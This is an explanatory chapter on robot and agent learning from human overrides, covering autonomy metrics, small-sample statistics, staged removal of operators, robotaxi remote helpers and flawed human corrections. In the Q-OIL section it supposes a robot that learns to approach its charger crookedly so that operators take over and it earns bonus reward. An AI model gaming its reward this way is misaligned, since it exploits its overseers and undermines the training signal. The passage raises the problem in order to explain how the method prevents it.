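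A stored example that looks similar to the current task may still be the wrong one to retrieve. Temiraliev and colleagues tested this with flat-pack furniture. They gave GPT-4o, an older multimodal model, either an item's own assembly manual or the manuals of three similar-looking items of the same type, and had it work out which of the item's parts connect. The correct manual helped more, because furniture that looks alike can go together differently. Their method used the correct manual to plan for a simulated robot, and improved success rates by over 20% compared with standard models. The manual shows where each leg goes, but the robot needs other skills to attach it.

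A similar problem could affect the docking robot. Two models of charger might look the same from the front, but one has its contacts on the left. A search based on camera images would return approaches to both models, and a policy trained on the mixture might aim between the two contact positions. Storing the charger's model number with each run would let the program exclude runs recorded with the other model.

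### Storing skills by name

A *skill library* keeps each behaviour as a separate item, with a description of when to use it and what should happen. Here is how a small library might look for the docking robot:

| Skill | When it applies | Effect to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the hall | The way is clear | Doorway less than 1 metre ahead |
| Pass the doorway | Doorway less than 1 metre ahead | Charger in view |
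| Line up | Charger in view | Less than 1 cm from the centre line |
| Dock | Less than 1 cm from the centre line | Current flows through the contacts |

A planning program can order skills by matching the effect of one to the condition of the next. If the robot starts in the room with the charger, the program can skip the first two skills.

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) built a fuller version in *Teach and Grow*. Besides the condition and the test, each of their Skill Blocks contains a general strategy, a way to find the relevant objects in the current scene, a list of controllers that can perform the skill, and steps to try if it fails. For example, the block for picking up a can of soup covers approaching the can, closing the gripper, lifting, and checking that the can is still held. It doesn't store the path or coordinates from the demonstrations, because the robot calculates new ones each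 time.

To make a block, the system splits a few demonstrations wherever the task's state changes, groups segments with the same effect and keeps what they share. It then tests the block in scenes absent from the demonstrations and records the conditions in which it worked. During a task, GPT-6 Astra chooses the blocks, runs one and checks its effect before deciding what to do next. The system never changes the models' weights. It keeps written records of failures and repairs in a second store, where people can read and correct them.

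The system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, matching the best trained policy in the comparison. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle and layout, it succeeded in 92.4%, compared with 89.7% for the next best. These figures don't measure how much the library contributes, because GPT-6 Astra also had good tools for planning movements and grasping objects. Nie and colleagues found that it could complete some tasks without any teaching, though not reliably.

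A smaller experiment tested the library itself. With six blocks, the robot failed all six trials on two related tasks. After Nie and colleagues added two blocks learned from three demonstrations, it succeeded in four of the six trials with the same models and controllers. With so few trials, the 95% intervals for the two success rates (0–39% and 30–90%) overlap. On the task that the two blocks came from, the new blocks solved all three test cases, as did the original six.

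The checks after each block are useful because errors accumulate over a sequence. If every skill works 95% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, a sequence of ten skills succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the robot detects each failure and can retry the skill once, each skill works 99.75% of the time and the sequence about 98%. As with repeated docking attempts, this assumes that the robot can recover and that the attempts are independent. In Nie and colleagues' tests from positions further away, the learned sequence stopped when an expected effect was missing, which prevented further mistakes but didn't complete the task.

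A sensible plan also doesn't help if the robot can't carry it out. All eight attempts in a separate set failed. Two failed before the robot had planned any movement, four because of problems with the path or calibration, and two because the gripper didn't close properly.

Stitching by value has no such checks, so an error in a value estimated near the charger can spread to the values of all the steps leading up to it. *QHyer* (2026) cites this build-up of errors as a reason to estimate values more directly.

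### New combinations and new skills

Combining known movements into a new route differs from learning a new movement. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, give the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the order. They distinguish between recognising a familiar routine, combining known relations and learning an unfamiliar rule. A robot that is good at one of these may still be poor at the others.

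The docking robot in the hall combined two recorded behaviours, driving to the doorway and turning right. If someone moved the charger into a narrow gap that the robot had to reverse into, and the log contained only forward driving, no combination of those runs would include reversing. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* notes that cautious value learning from a fixed log has no evidence for giving a high value to an action that isn't in the log. Retrieval would find nothing suitable, and a skill library would have no block to choose.

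Blending and bridging go slightly further because they produce movements that no one recorded. Robonaut's program generated plausible paths to points just outside the original box. But in every recording the hand closed around an upright wrench, and Campbell and colleagues left other grasps and orientations for later experiments. NEEDLE's bridges are short, and the network that proposes them learns from recorded movements.

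Success on an unfamiliar task doesn't prove that a robot has learned a new skill. To find out whether it has, Nie and colleagues propose testing a growing library on four kinds of task: old ones, new combinations of known skills, familiar actions on new objects, and tasks that need a behaviour the library lacks. They have not yet run this test.

The operator's time is probably best spent demonstrating behaviours the robot has not yet recorded. Suppose the docking robot has four ways to cross a room, three ways to pass a doorway and five ways to dock, and can combine them freely in that order. It then has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 complete routes. An override showing how to get through a half-open door could add 20 more, while another recording of an ordinary doorway would add none.

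## Withdrawing the operator and testing the agent alone

Suppose developers have retrained the docking robot on its 25 overrides and now want to run it without the operator. They need to test it with nobody helping, because when an operator steps in, the robot can reach the charger even on runs it would have failed alone.

### What to measure

Five measures are useful, and each has a weakness. Here they are for the original 50 runs, assuming that every run ended on the charger:

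| Measure | Docking robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help: runs completed with no operator action, as a share of all runs | 25 of 50, or 50% | Ignores speed |
| Override rate: overrides per run, or the operator's share of the time | 0.5 per run, or 3.3% of the time | Depends on the operator as well as the robot |
| Time between overrides: autonomous driving time divided by the number of overrides | 116 seconds | Averages can hide clusters |
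| Throughput: tasks completed per hour | 60, with no pauses between runs | May include rescued runs |
| Performance in untaught conditions: success without help where nobody gave corrections | Not yet tested | Depends on which conditions the tester picks |

Throughput matters because a robot can avoid mistakes by moving slowly. If the retrained robot always docks but takes three minutes instead of one, it does a third as much work in the same time. Besides success rates, Amin and colleagues reported espressos and laundry items per hour, which would reveal such a slowdown.

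Clusters of overrides show where the robot can already work alone. Over ten runs, one robot might need an override in every run, while another needs ten in a single run because of a cable on the floor. Both average one override per run, but the second robot needs no operator when the floor is clear.

### Why fewer overrides can mislead

An override happens when the robot has a problem, the operator notices it and the operator decides to act. The override rate is therefore roughly the product of three probabilities. The docking robot had a problem in half of its runs, and the operator dealt with every one, so the rate was 0.5 per run. Suppose that a month later the policy is the same, but the operator is now watching three robots, notices only 60% of the problems and doesn't act on half of those because the robot often recovers without help. The rate falls by 70%, to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

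Tiredness could have the same effect. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and six other self-driving companies described how they manage the people who help their vehicles remotely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility's get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The letters contain no figures on how many problems staff miss late in a shift.

The rate also falls if the tasks get easier, for example because the household stops leaving shoes in front of the charger. It can rise if the tasks get harder, even while the policy improves. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities and more.

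California used to collect a kind of override rate for self-driving cars. Companies testing there had to report every *disengagement*, which included failures of the technology and cases where safety required the test driver to take over. The state dropped this requirement in April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV agreed with commenters that the old reports could include too many routine events with no bearing on safety.

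Companies must now report total miles, hard braking during testing, takeovers that follow a system failure, and *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. These events probably reflect safety better than the old count. But the figures may no longer include takeovers by test drivers before anything has malfunctioned.

Developers can check a falling override rate by having a second person review runs in which nobody intervened. If that person finds more and more moments that needed an override, the operator is probably missing problems or tolerating them. Developers can also withhold help where failure is harmless, as UniIntervene++ does during training.

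### How much a small test can show

Robonaut grasped its wrench in 20 of 23 tests, or 87%. A robot with a true success rate of only 75% would do at least that well about one time in seven. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Several recent robotics papers use the Wilson interval:

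[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96. For 20 successes in 23 trials, the interval runs from 68% to 95%.

Ten trials, a common number in robotics, give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests automatically generated robot policies, lists the confidence intervals for every possible result of ten trials. Seven successes give an interval of 40% to 89%, and even ten successes are consistent with a true rate as low as 72%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences smaller than 10 percentage points. That may still be too few, since by a standard calculation a developer needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting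 an improvement from 80% to 90%.

A perfect record is also limited evidence that an agent no longer needs its operator. If the docking robot needed an override in 5% of its runs, the chance of seeing none in 60 runs would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. (A two-sided interval, like the one above, extends to 6%.) A robot that needs help once in every 20 runs would still need it daily in a busy warehouse. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the true rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

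These calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or are run back to back. If the docking robot does all 60 runs on one sunny afternoon, the developers have tested it in only one kind of light.

### A fair test

The developers should choose the tasks and write down what counts as success before testing. For the docking robot, they could mark 100 starting positions on the floor, including crooked ones, and require a charging current within 60 seconds with no collision. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) describes a similar real-robot test, with 30 runs per task and varied object positions. To pass one task, the robot had to leave a gear stably seated after letting go, which the researchers judged from the final scene and a video.

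A run counts as a failure if the operator helps at all, even with a small nudge, and even if the robot might have recovered alone. Someone can still stand by with an emergency stop, but using it also counts as a failure, since otherwise the results would leave out the worst attempts.

The obvious baseline for the new policy is the policy from before the overrides, tested from the same positions. Alternating between the two is better than testing one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, when the light has changed. Both should choose actions at the same rate because, as *Physical AI* notes, changing the control rate changes the system under test. To find out whether the overrides were worth collecting, a developer also needs to compare the new policy with one trained on an equal amount of new demonstrations, as Mandlekar and colleagues did.

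A difference between two methods can be real even if their confidence intervals overlap. In the test with the gears, another task was to lift the lid off a dish. The new method succeeded in 20 of 30 runs (49–81%) and the best alternative in 10 of 30 (19–51%). The intervals overlap slightly, but if the two methods were equally good, a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time. If a test covers several tasks, evaluators should compare the methods within each task before combining the results, as in *DreamAvoid* (2026), which ran each method 40 times on each of four real-robot tasks.

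Robot trials take a long time, but stopping as soon as the new policy is ahead makes it easier to mistake a lucky streak for an improvement. *Sequential tests* account for this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each early look. *Physical AI* cites one that needed up to 32% fewer trials than alternatives of equal accuracy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures other than success or failure. For the docking robot, such a measure could give partial credit for reaching the charger without making contact.

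Developers could start with small tests in conditions the agent wasn't taught in, such as ten runs each with a new floor, dim light, a moved charger and a different charger model. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that small screening tests like these can rank the changes but can't establish that any one of them did harm. For that, it recommends about 100 real runs per reported rate. Developers could therefore use their remaining runs on the condition that looked worst.

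Finally, the developers should retest the robot's old skills, because retraining can damage them, as it did in Xu and colleagues' book task. Small tests are more likely to reveal a large loss than a moderate one. If the success rate for docking from straight ahead dropped from 95% to 80%, the robot would still have a 38% chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten runs.

### Withdrawing the operator in stages

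After passing such a test, the docking robot could lose its operator gradually. These thresholds are illustrative, and a robot that could injure someone would need much stricter ones:

| Stage | What the operator does | Condition for moving on | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | Watches every run and can take over at any time | No overrides in 60 runs chosen in advance, and no missed problems in the recordings | Any collision, which sends the robot back to training |
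| Help on request | Takes over when the robot asks | No failures without a request in 300 runs | A failure or collision without a request |
| Spot checks | Reviews a random 5% of runs | None: the checks continue | A problem in a reviewed run, or a new floor, charger or policy |

The 60 runs have to be chosen in advance. If the operator keeps watching until 60 runs in a row need no help, a robot that needs help in 5% of its runs will eventually pass by luck.

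Help on request works only for problems that the robot can detect. A policy that confidently mistakes a sunlit window for the charger won't ask for help, so it makes sense to start random reviews at this stage too. Random reviews can miss rare problems, though. If the robot bumps into furniture in 1% of 1,000 weekly runs and someone reviews 50 of them, the chance of seeing at least one bump is about 40%. Reviewing runs that took unusually long would probably find more bumps, but those runs aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

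A new policy should go back at least one stage, because the earlier results came from a different policy. The new one may have lost the skills that justified withdrawing the operator.

California now requires companies to withdraw the safety driver from self-driving vehicles in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial use. Each phase of testing requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

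The mileage alone is fairly weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of accident would still be compatible with a rate of about one every 17,000 miles. Much of the confidence in the car therefore has to come from the safety case.

The state can now also limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in the car again. Before 2026, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. After several incidents involving the robotaxi company Cruise, the state therefore had to negotiate a voluntary halving of Cruise's fleet in August 2023.

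### Robots in homes and factories

1X sells its $20,000 home robot, NEO, with human help included. In what 1X calls Expert Mode, remote operators wearing virtual-reality headsets directly control the robot's body at times the owner has scheduled. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that owners can also list difficult tasks for the operators to do. This remote control also seems to provide training data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that technicians can take over with the owner's permission and "ostensibly" train the robot's AI model. The Chinese company Unitree likewise tells customers that most tasks will require remote control to train its robots, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

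NEO's override rate would be easy to misread. An owner who schedules an operator to do the laundry every Tuesday may never see the robot fail at it, because the robot never attempts it alone. A more useful measure would be the share of all chores, including those on the Expert Mode list, that the robot completes without an operator.

Much of the remote control of industrial robots happens before they start work. People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre where 40 people operate robots in mock-up factories, shops, offices, homes and laboratories. They produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, about 500 per operator, which staff check and label before training. This is demonstration rather than override, and the daily total doesn't show how well the trained robots work alone. Aktoria Robotics hires out remote operators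 to help robots that are already at work, which is closer to override.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Most remote helpers for driverless cars don't drive. They give advice, and the car decides whether and how to follow it. In their letters to Markey, written in February and March 2026, the seven companies described these arrangements:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Stated uses of the records |
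|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Product improvements, safety analysis |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | Incident review, staff training |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Training data for the driving system, safety analysis |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Safety analysis, improvements |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it | Performance audits, safety analysis |
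| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | Audits, staff training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Reviews and audits |

Only Tesla describes direct driving as part of its service. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped, and can then drive it at up to 2 miles per hour, or 10 if the car's system allows it. Tesla calls this rare and says staff must first try everything else, such as a command to move a short distance forward or back. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

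The difference affects what the cars can learn. When a Tesla employee drives the car, the log can contain the person's steering and its results, as with any override. When a Motional employee approves a path, the car's own system still does the steering, and the log contains a judgement about a plan, which is closer to a label. Motional is the most explicit about learning from these records, saying that paths reviewed by people can become "high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for help.

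Motional also reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The cars have probably become better at getting around obstacles, but a share of all interactions doesn't show whether they need help less often. The share would also fall if the number of obstacle requests stayed the same and other requests increased.

None of the companies would disclose how often its vehicles receive help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before a person answers. May Mobility said that the lack of standard definitions would make comparisons misleading. These are fair objections to publishing a raw count, but Markey had also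 asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That proportion would answer much of Waymo's objection.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to about 11,760 staff hours a week, or at most two minutes per ride even if the staff are never idle. This is too little time to supervise every car continuously, but it doesn't rule out frequent requests, since Waymo says that a typical interaction lasts only seconds.

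These staffing figures date from February, and the service has grown since. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September.

California's new reports won't fill the gap either, because they count a car as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. If a car stops, gets advice and then drives on by itself, the stop apparently doesn't count, however much the car needed the advice. Advice can have serious effects, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's use of remote helpers.

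### Software agents

The user of a software agent is often also its operator. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn off these approvals and let the agent work, interrupting when they see a problem. An interruption is closer to an emergency stop than to an override, because the user usually then gives new instructions instead of taking the next step themselves.

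In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how often users let an agent run without manual approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

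A likely reason experienced users interrupt the agent more often is that they have stopped checking every action in advance and step in during the work instead. They may also set harder tasks, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean that the agent works worse for them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that some users may be changing a default setting to suit themselves. The rise in automatic approval therefore does not directly measure how reliable the agent is.

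The same study shows why an average time between interventions can mislead. The median stretch of work stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Most users were still giving the agent short jobs, so the median hardly reflected what it could do alone.

An operator can override a browser agent while it works, but corrections made after it finishes are harder to count. If someone accepts an agent's code and rewrites half of it an hour later in another program, the agent's log may show no interventions. To measure whether the agent succeeded without help, the developer would have to compare what it delivered with what the user kept.

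## When the operator teaches the wrong thing

Most training methods assume that an override is better than what the agent was doing. Overrides from a hurried or inexperienced operator often aren't. Even a skilled operator may correct a mistake too late, or for reasons the agent can't sense.

### How people override

*Q-OIL* measured this with eight people familiar with remote control, who each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. Their 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which about 40,000 were overrides. The researchers trained a strong reference policy and value network for each task to estimate how good any action was.

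People rarely took over because of a single bad action. The robot's actions were about as close to the best available action when people took over as when they didn't. People took over after progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. If the hypothetical docking robot shuffles back and forth in front of its charger, no single movement looks wrong, but the operator eventually loses patience.

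RLIF and MILE both assume that people judge the robot's current action. On held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of overrides, and a rule based on single bad actions identified 45%. But only 17.5% of the moments the stalled-progress rule flagged were actual overrides, so people's timing remains hard to predict.

The rule for when simulated operators react affects which training method looks best. Simulated operators who reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking of six methods as four real operators, while those who reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. This is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated operators alone.

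The corrections themselves were often poor. *Q-OIL* scores an action as

steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action,

so a perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and overrides 3.16. If the docking robot were 40 steps from its charger after the best action, a score of 3.16 would put it about 126 steps away. Overrides start from awkward positions, which may explain part of the gap. But 30.1% of overrides left the robot further from success than when they began, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. The lower figure is hardly better than a coin toss.

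An operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether to trust their corrections. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched a robot explore four simulated tunnels and could redirect it once in each. Novices intervened earliest, but with their help the robot did not cover significantly more area than it did alone. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced users and 4.2 for those in between. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any human help. The study had only five experienced users, and 19 of the 27 participants gave confidence ratings.

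### Treating corrections as hints

*Q-OIL* also proposes a training method that treats corrections as suggestions. Each override step earns a small bonus on top of the task's reward. This bonus makes the policy more likely to try what the operator did, and the task's reward then determines whether it keeps doing it.

A bonus for override steps also raises the estimated value of the steps that lead to them. Suppose the docking robot earns 1 for docking and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.99, and each override step earns a bonus of 0.1. A 40-step override then earns bonuses worth about 3.3, more than three times the reward for docking. With a single value estimate, the robot would learn to approach crookedly so that the operator takes over.

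*Q-OIL* avoids this by keeping two estimates:

- task estimate ← reward + γ × (task estimate at the next step)
- optimistic estimate ← reward + bonus + γ × (task estimate at the next step)

The policy favours actions with a high optimistic estimate, but both estimates use the task estimate, which contains no bonuses, to value later steps. The operator's turn therefore gets an extra 0.1, none of which passes back to the crooked approach that led to it. As the robot needs less help, override steps make up a smaller share of the log and the bonus matters less. A weak imitation term, which doesn't fade, also pulls the policy towards the corrections.

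On three real-robot tasks with one operator, success rates were 10–50% higher than with other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. A two-armed robot trained with the bonus put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, but never succeeded when trained without it. The bonus also cut the number of takeovers during training from 36 to 17. When the task was pouring coffee beans, the success rate was 70% with the bonus and 30% without it, from only ten trials each.

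*Q-OIL* reduces the harm from bad corrections but does not remove it, and robots still performed better when they had better teachers. In simulation, plain imitation was competitive with *Q-OIL* when the teacher always succeeded, and *Q-OIL*'s lead was largest with the weakest teachers.

### Separating recovery from fumbling

Humanoid robots are especially hard to take over. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator using a motion-capture system and a headset had to match the robot's body and hand pose before control switched. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled a hand back or needed time to adapt. Policies trained with HG-DAgger on these overrides did worse than policies trained on demonstrations alone, and often moved hesitantly too.

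*ROVE* divides each corrected run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. Nearly every step carries a penalty of 1, and the last step of the adaptation carries a penalty of 500. The robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling get low values because they come before the large penalty. The recovery comes after it, so its value depends on how quickly it finishes the task.

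The value network is also deliberately optimistic. In training, an estimate that is too low counts with a weight of 0.7 and one that is too high with a weight of 0.3. Suppose the docking robot's total reward from one position is −100 after a good recovery and −300 after a clumsy one, and both are equally common. An ordinary estimate would be −200, but this one solves

0.7 × (−100 − *V*) = 0.3 × (*V* + 300),

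which gives −160. A recovery therefore has to be better than average to count as an improvement. The policy learns from labelled actions, as in RECAP, but only the 30% with the highest advantage get the positive label. RECAP gives that label to every correction.

Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). When the researchers put the penalty at the start of the override, in a version that looked further ahead, success at erasing fell from 65% to 50%. This fits their reasoning, but the difference is only three trials out of 20.

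This filters out many bad corrections, but it can only prefer the best behaviour in the log. If every operator handles the toaster badly, the network has no good recovery to learn from.

### Corrections that come too late

A late override shows the agent how to get out of trouble but not what it originally did wrong. Zhu and colleagues developed a method that accounts for how late each override was. In their test on a simulated humanoid, it recovered about 63% of the reward that ordinary imitation lost when corrections came late.

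The gain with human operators was larger at a simulated roundabout than at an intersection. At the roundabout, 24% of runs ended in a crash or off the proper road, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger. At the intersection, the figures were 40% and 45%.

When an operator rescues a run, training can also credit the run's success to the mistake that made the rescue necessary, as can happen in RECAP. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this by crediting a run's success or failure only to the policy's own steps after the override. It uses the operator's steps as examples to imitate and as evidence of progress. However, it doesn't identify which step before the override was wrong.

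It may be better to help the operator step in sooner. Jiang and colleagues used a headset that previews the robot's next 1.5 seconds of movement. They counted needless recovery movements in successful runs by policies trained with ordinary imitation. Policies trained on corrections made without the preview produced 214 such movements in 120 runs, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections made with it. But a short preview reveals only mistakes that are about to become visible. If the docking robot took a wrong turn ten seconds before its crooked approach, the operator might have seen nothing wrong in the preview at that point.

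### Operators who disagree

Operators differ even in how much help they think a robot needs. Ai and colleagues had three people separately train a robot to hang up a mug. In the first round, the operators controlled the robot for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of its running time. Over all three rounds, the shares fell to 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%, so each person's corrections seem to have helped, though combining several people's corrections in one policy is harder.

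One problem is that people choose different routes that are equally good. In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) tested this in a simple maze where a robot could pass above or below an obstacle, with demonstrations split evenly between the two routes. Behaviour cloning averaged the two directions, got stuck at the fork and failed all 100 trials.

Datta and colleagues instead trained a network to give each possible action a score, called its *energy*, with lower scores for better actions. Up and down can then both get low scores while their average gets a high one. This got the robot past the fork, but it still failed every trial because a simulated wind pushed it away from the situations in the demonstrations. When supervisors also corrected it during training, it succeeded every time.

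The method also needs a different test for unfamiliar situations. Many automatic gates call the operator when several networks propose different actions, but at the fork the networks may disagree only because both routes are good. Datta and colleagues therefore compare two networks' whole patterns of scores. In a simulation with 100 robots stacking cubes and supervisors following four strategies, their method completed 26.7 tasks on average, compared with 7.0 for an earlier fleet method. Their method largely removes the averaging problem, but it assumes that every supervisor is nearly optimal.

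When some operators are worse than others, the program has to estimate whose actions to trust. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this without anyone rating the operators. It trains a network to predict which operator produced each action. Suppose one docking operator acts well 90% of the time and another 10%, and each provides half the data. A good action then has a 90% chance of coming from the first operator, so an action typical of that operator is probably good. The program starts with a guess at these percentages, uses them to score the actions, re-estimates the percentages from the scores, and repeats. Someone must check at least one action, because the program may otherwise score good actions as bad and bad ones as good.

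With six simulated demonstrators whose skill ranged from 10% to 90%, over 99% of the actions the program rated good were good. When all six had skill between 5% and 15%, this fell to 43–79%, depending on the task. Further training, in which the agent also practised, raised it to 88–99.9%. But these demonstrators all mixed the same good policy with the same bad one. Real operators have their own bad habits, so the method would probably work less well for them.

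Some disagreements are about goals. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people take over from a browser agent when it makes an error or gets stuck in a loop, but also when it goes against a preference they haven't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. A policy trained on that override might buy the same brand for everyone. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) considers actions close to the recorded one that the person might have meant. This helps when teachers are clumsy or inconsistent, but the paper lists teachers with different goals as a limitation. A developer could record whose preference each override expresses and give the policy that information.

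### Information the agent cannot sense

If the docking operator uses a ceiling camera to steer around a cable that the robot can't see, the log contains a swerve with no visible cause. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) points out that more data can't make up for the missing signal.

The usual remedy is to show the operator only what the robot records. *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) tested this on box-pushing robots, using 20,000 samples from an operator who saw only the live picture from the robot's onboard camera. Every policy tested did substantially better with these samples than with data collected while the operator watched the robots directly, even though the restricted operator may have chosen worse routes. The task remained difficult, and the samples were demonstrations rather than overrides.

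Even when the operator sees only through the robot's camera, the record may not show the reason for a choice. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes a task in which the operator chooses which arm should reach for a block. If the operator chooses before the block comes into view, the record contains no visible reason for the choice. The paper therefore recommends that the robot look for the block first, and that the record include leaning, turning the head and any earlier images that the decision depends on.

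The docking operator could likewise turn the robot's camera towards an obstacle before steering around it. This removes the fault when the robot's sensors can detect the obstacle and there is time to look. It doesn't help with a cable the camera can't detect, or with one the operator remembers from the previous run.

### Policies that learn the wrong cue

A policy can also receive all the information it needs and rely on the wrong part of it, a problem called *causal confusion*. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic example. A car's camera records both the road and a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is already on. When the network drives alone, nothing prompts it to start braking.

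Overrides can create cues like this. If the docking robot has a red lamp that lights up during remote control, and the charger reflects the light, the policy could learn to straighten the robot when red appears. That cue would be missing when the robot works alone, because the lamp stays off.

The agent's previous action is a more common false cue, because most actions resemble the one before. Suppose a robot drives straight through a 600-step docking run except for one steady correction. A policy that always repeats the previous action would be wrong only when the correction starts and ends, so it would match about 99.7% of the log. But it would never begin a correction by itself. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as low error on recorded data but poor performance when the policy acts. Developers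 therefore have to let the agent act to detect the problem.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) studied the effect by displaying the previous action as a number on the screen in Atari games. Its remedy is to train one policy that can work with different sets of cues, then let the agent act to find the set that works. The number of possible sets doubles with every added cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the earlier paper's tests used simplified environments with a deliberately added false cue. Its own method deals only with the previous action, but doesn't need the agent to act during training.

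Pfrommer and colleagues start the system from different positions to find which features they can safely hide from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. The method may still leave some misleading features visible, and they tested it only on two simple control problems.

Another approach is to collect data in which the false cue no longer predicts the operator's action. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a supervisor moved the target or disturbed the robot's path so that the operator had to recover, and past movements then predicted the next action less well. Ordinary overrides should have a similar effect, because they begin where the right action differs from what the agent was doing. But they don't remove the problem completely, because a cue such as the red lamp is present in every override. The developer would have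 to cover the lamp or remove it from the images.

### Lapses of attention

Zhu and colleagues noticed lapses in their operators' attention, though they hadn't set out to study it. In the driving simulations, operators several times failed to react in time. Others saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves and its operator comes to trust it.

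When the operator misses an agent's mistake, the log records it as ordinary behaviour. This does more harm with methods that treat the lack of a correction as approval, such as Guo and colleagues' residual policy. Zhu and colleagues' delay ratings don't help, because there is no override to rate.

An agent that asks for help needs less constant watching. Most participants in the tunnel study, especially the novices, preferred this approach. In the ThriftyDAgger study, operators also got more done when the robots called them. Someone still has to review some runs for mistakes the agent doesn't detect. None of these studies measured how attention changes over a full working shift.

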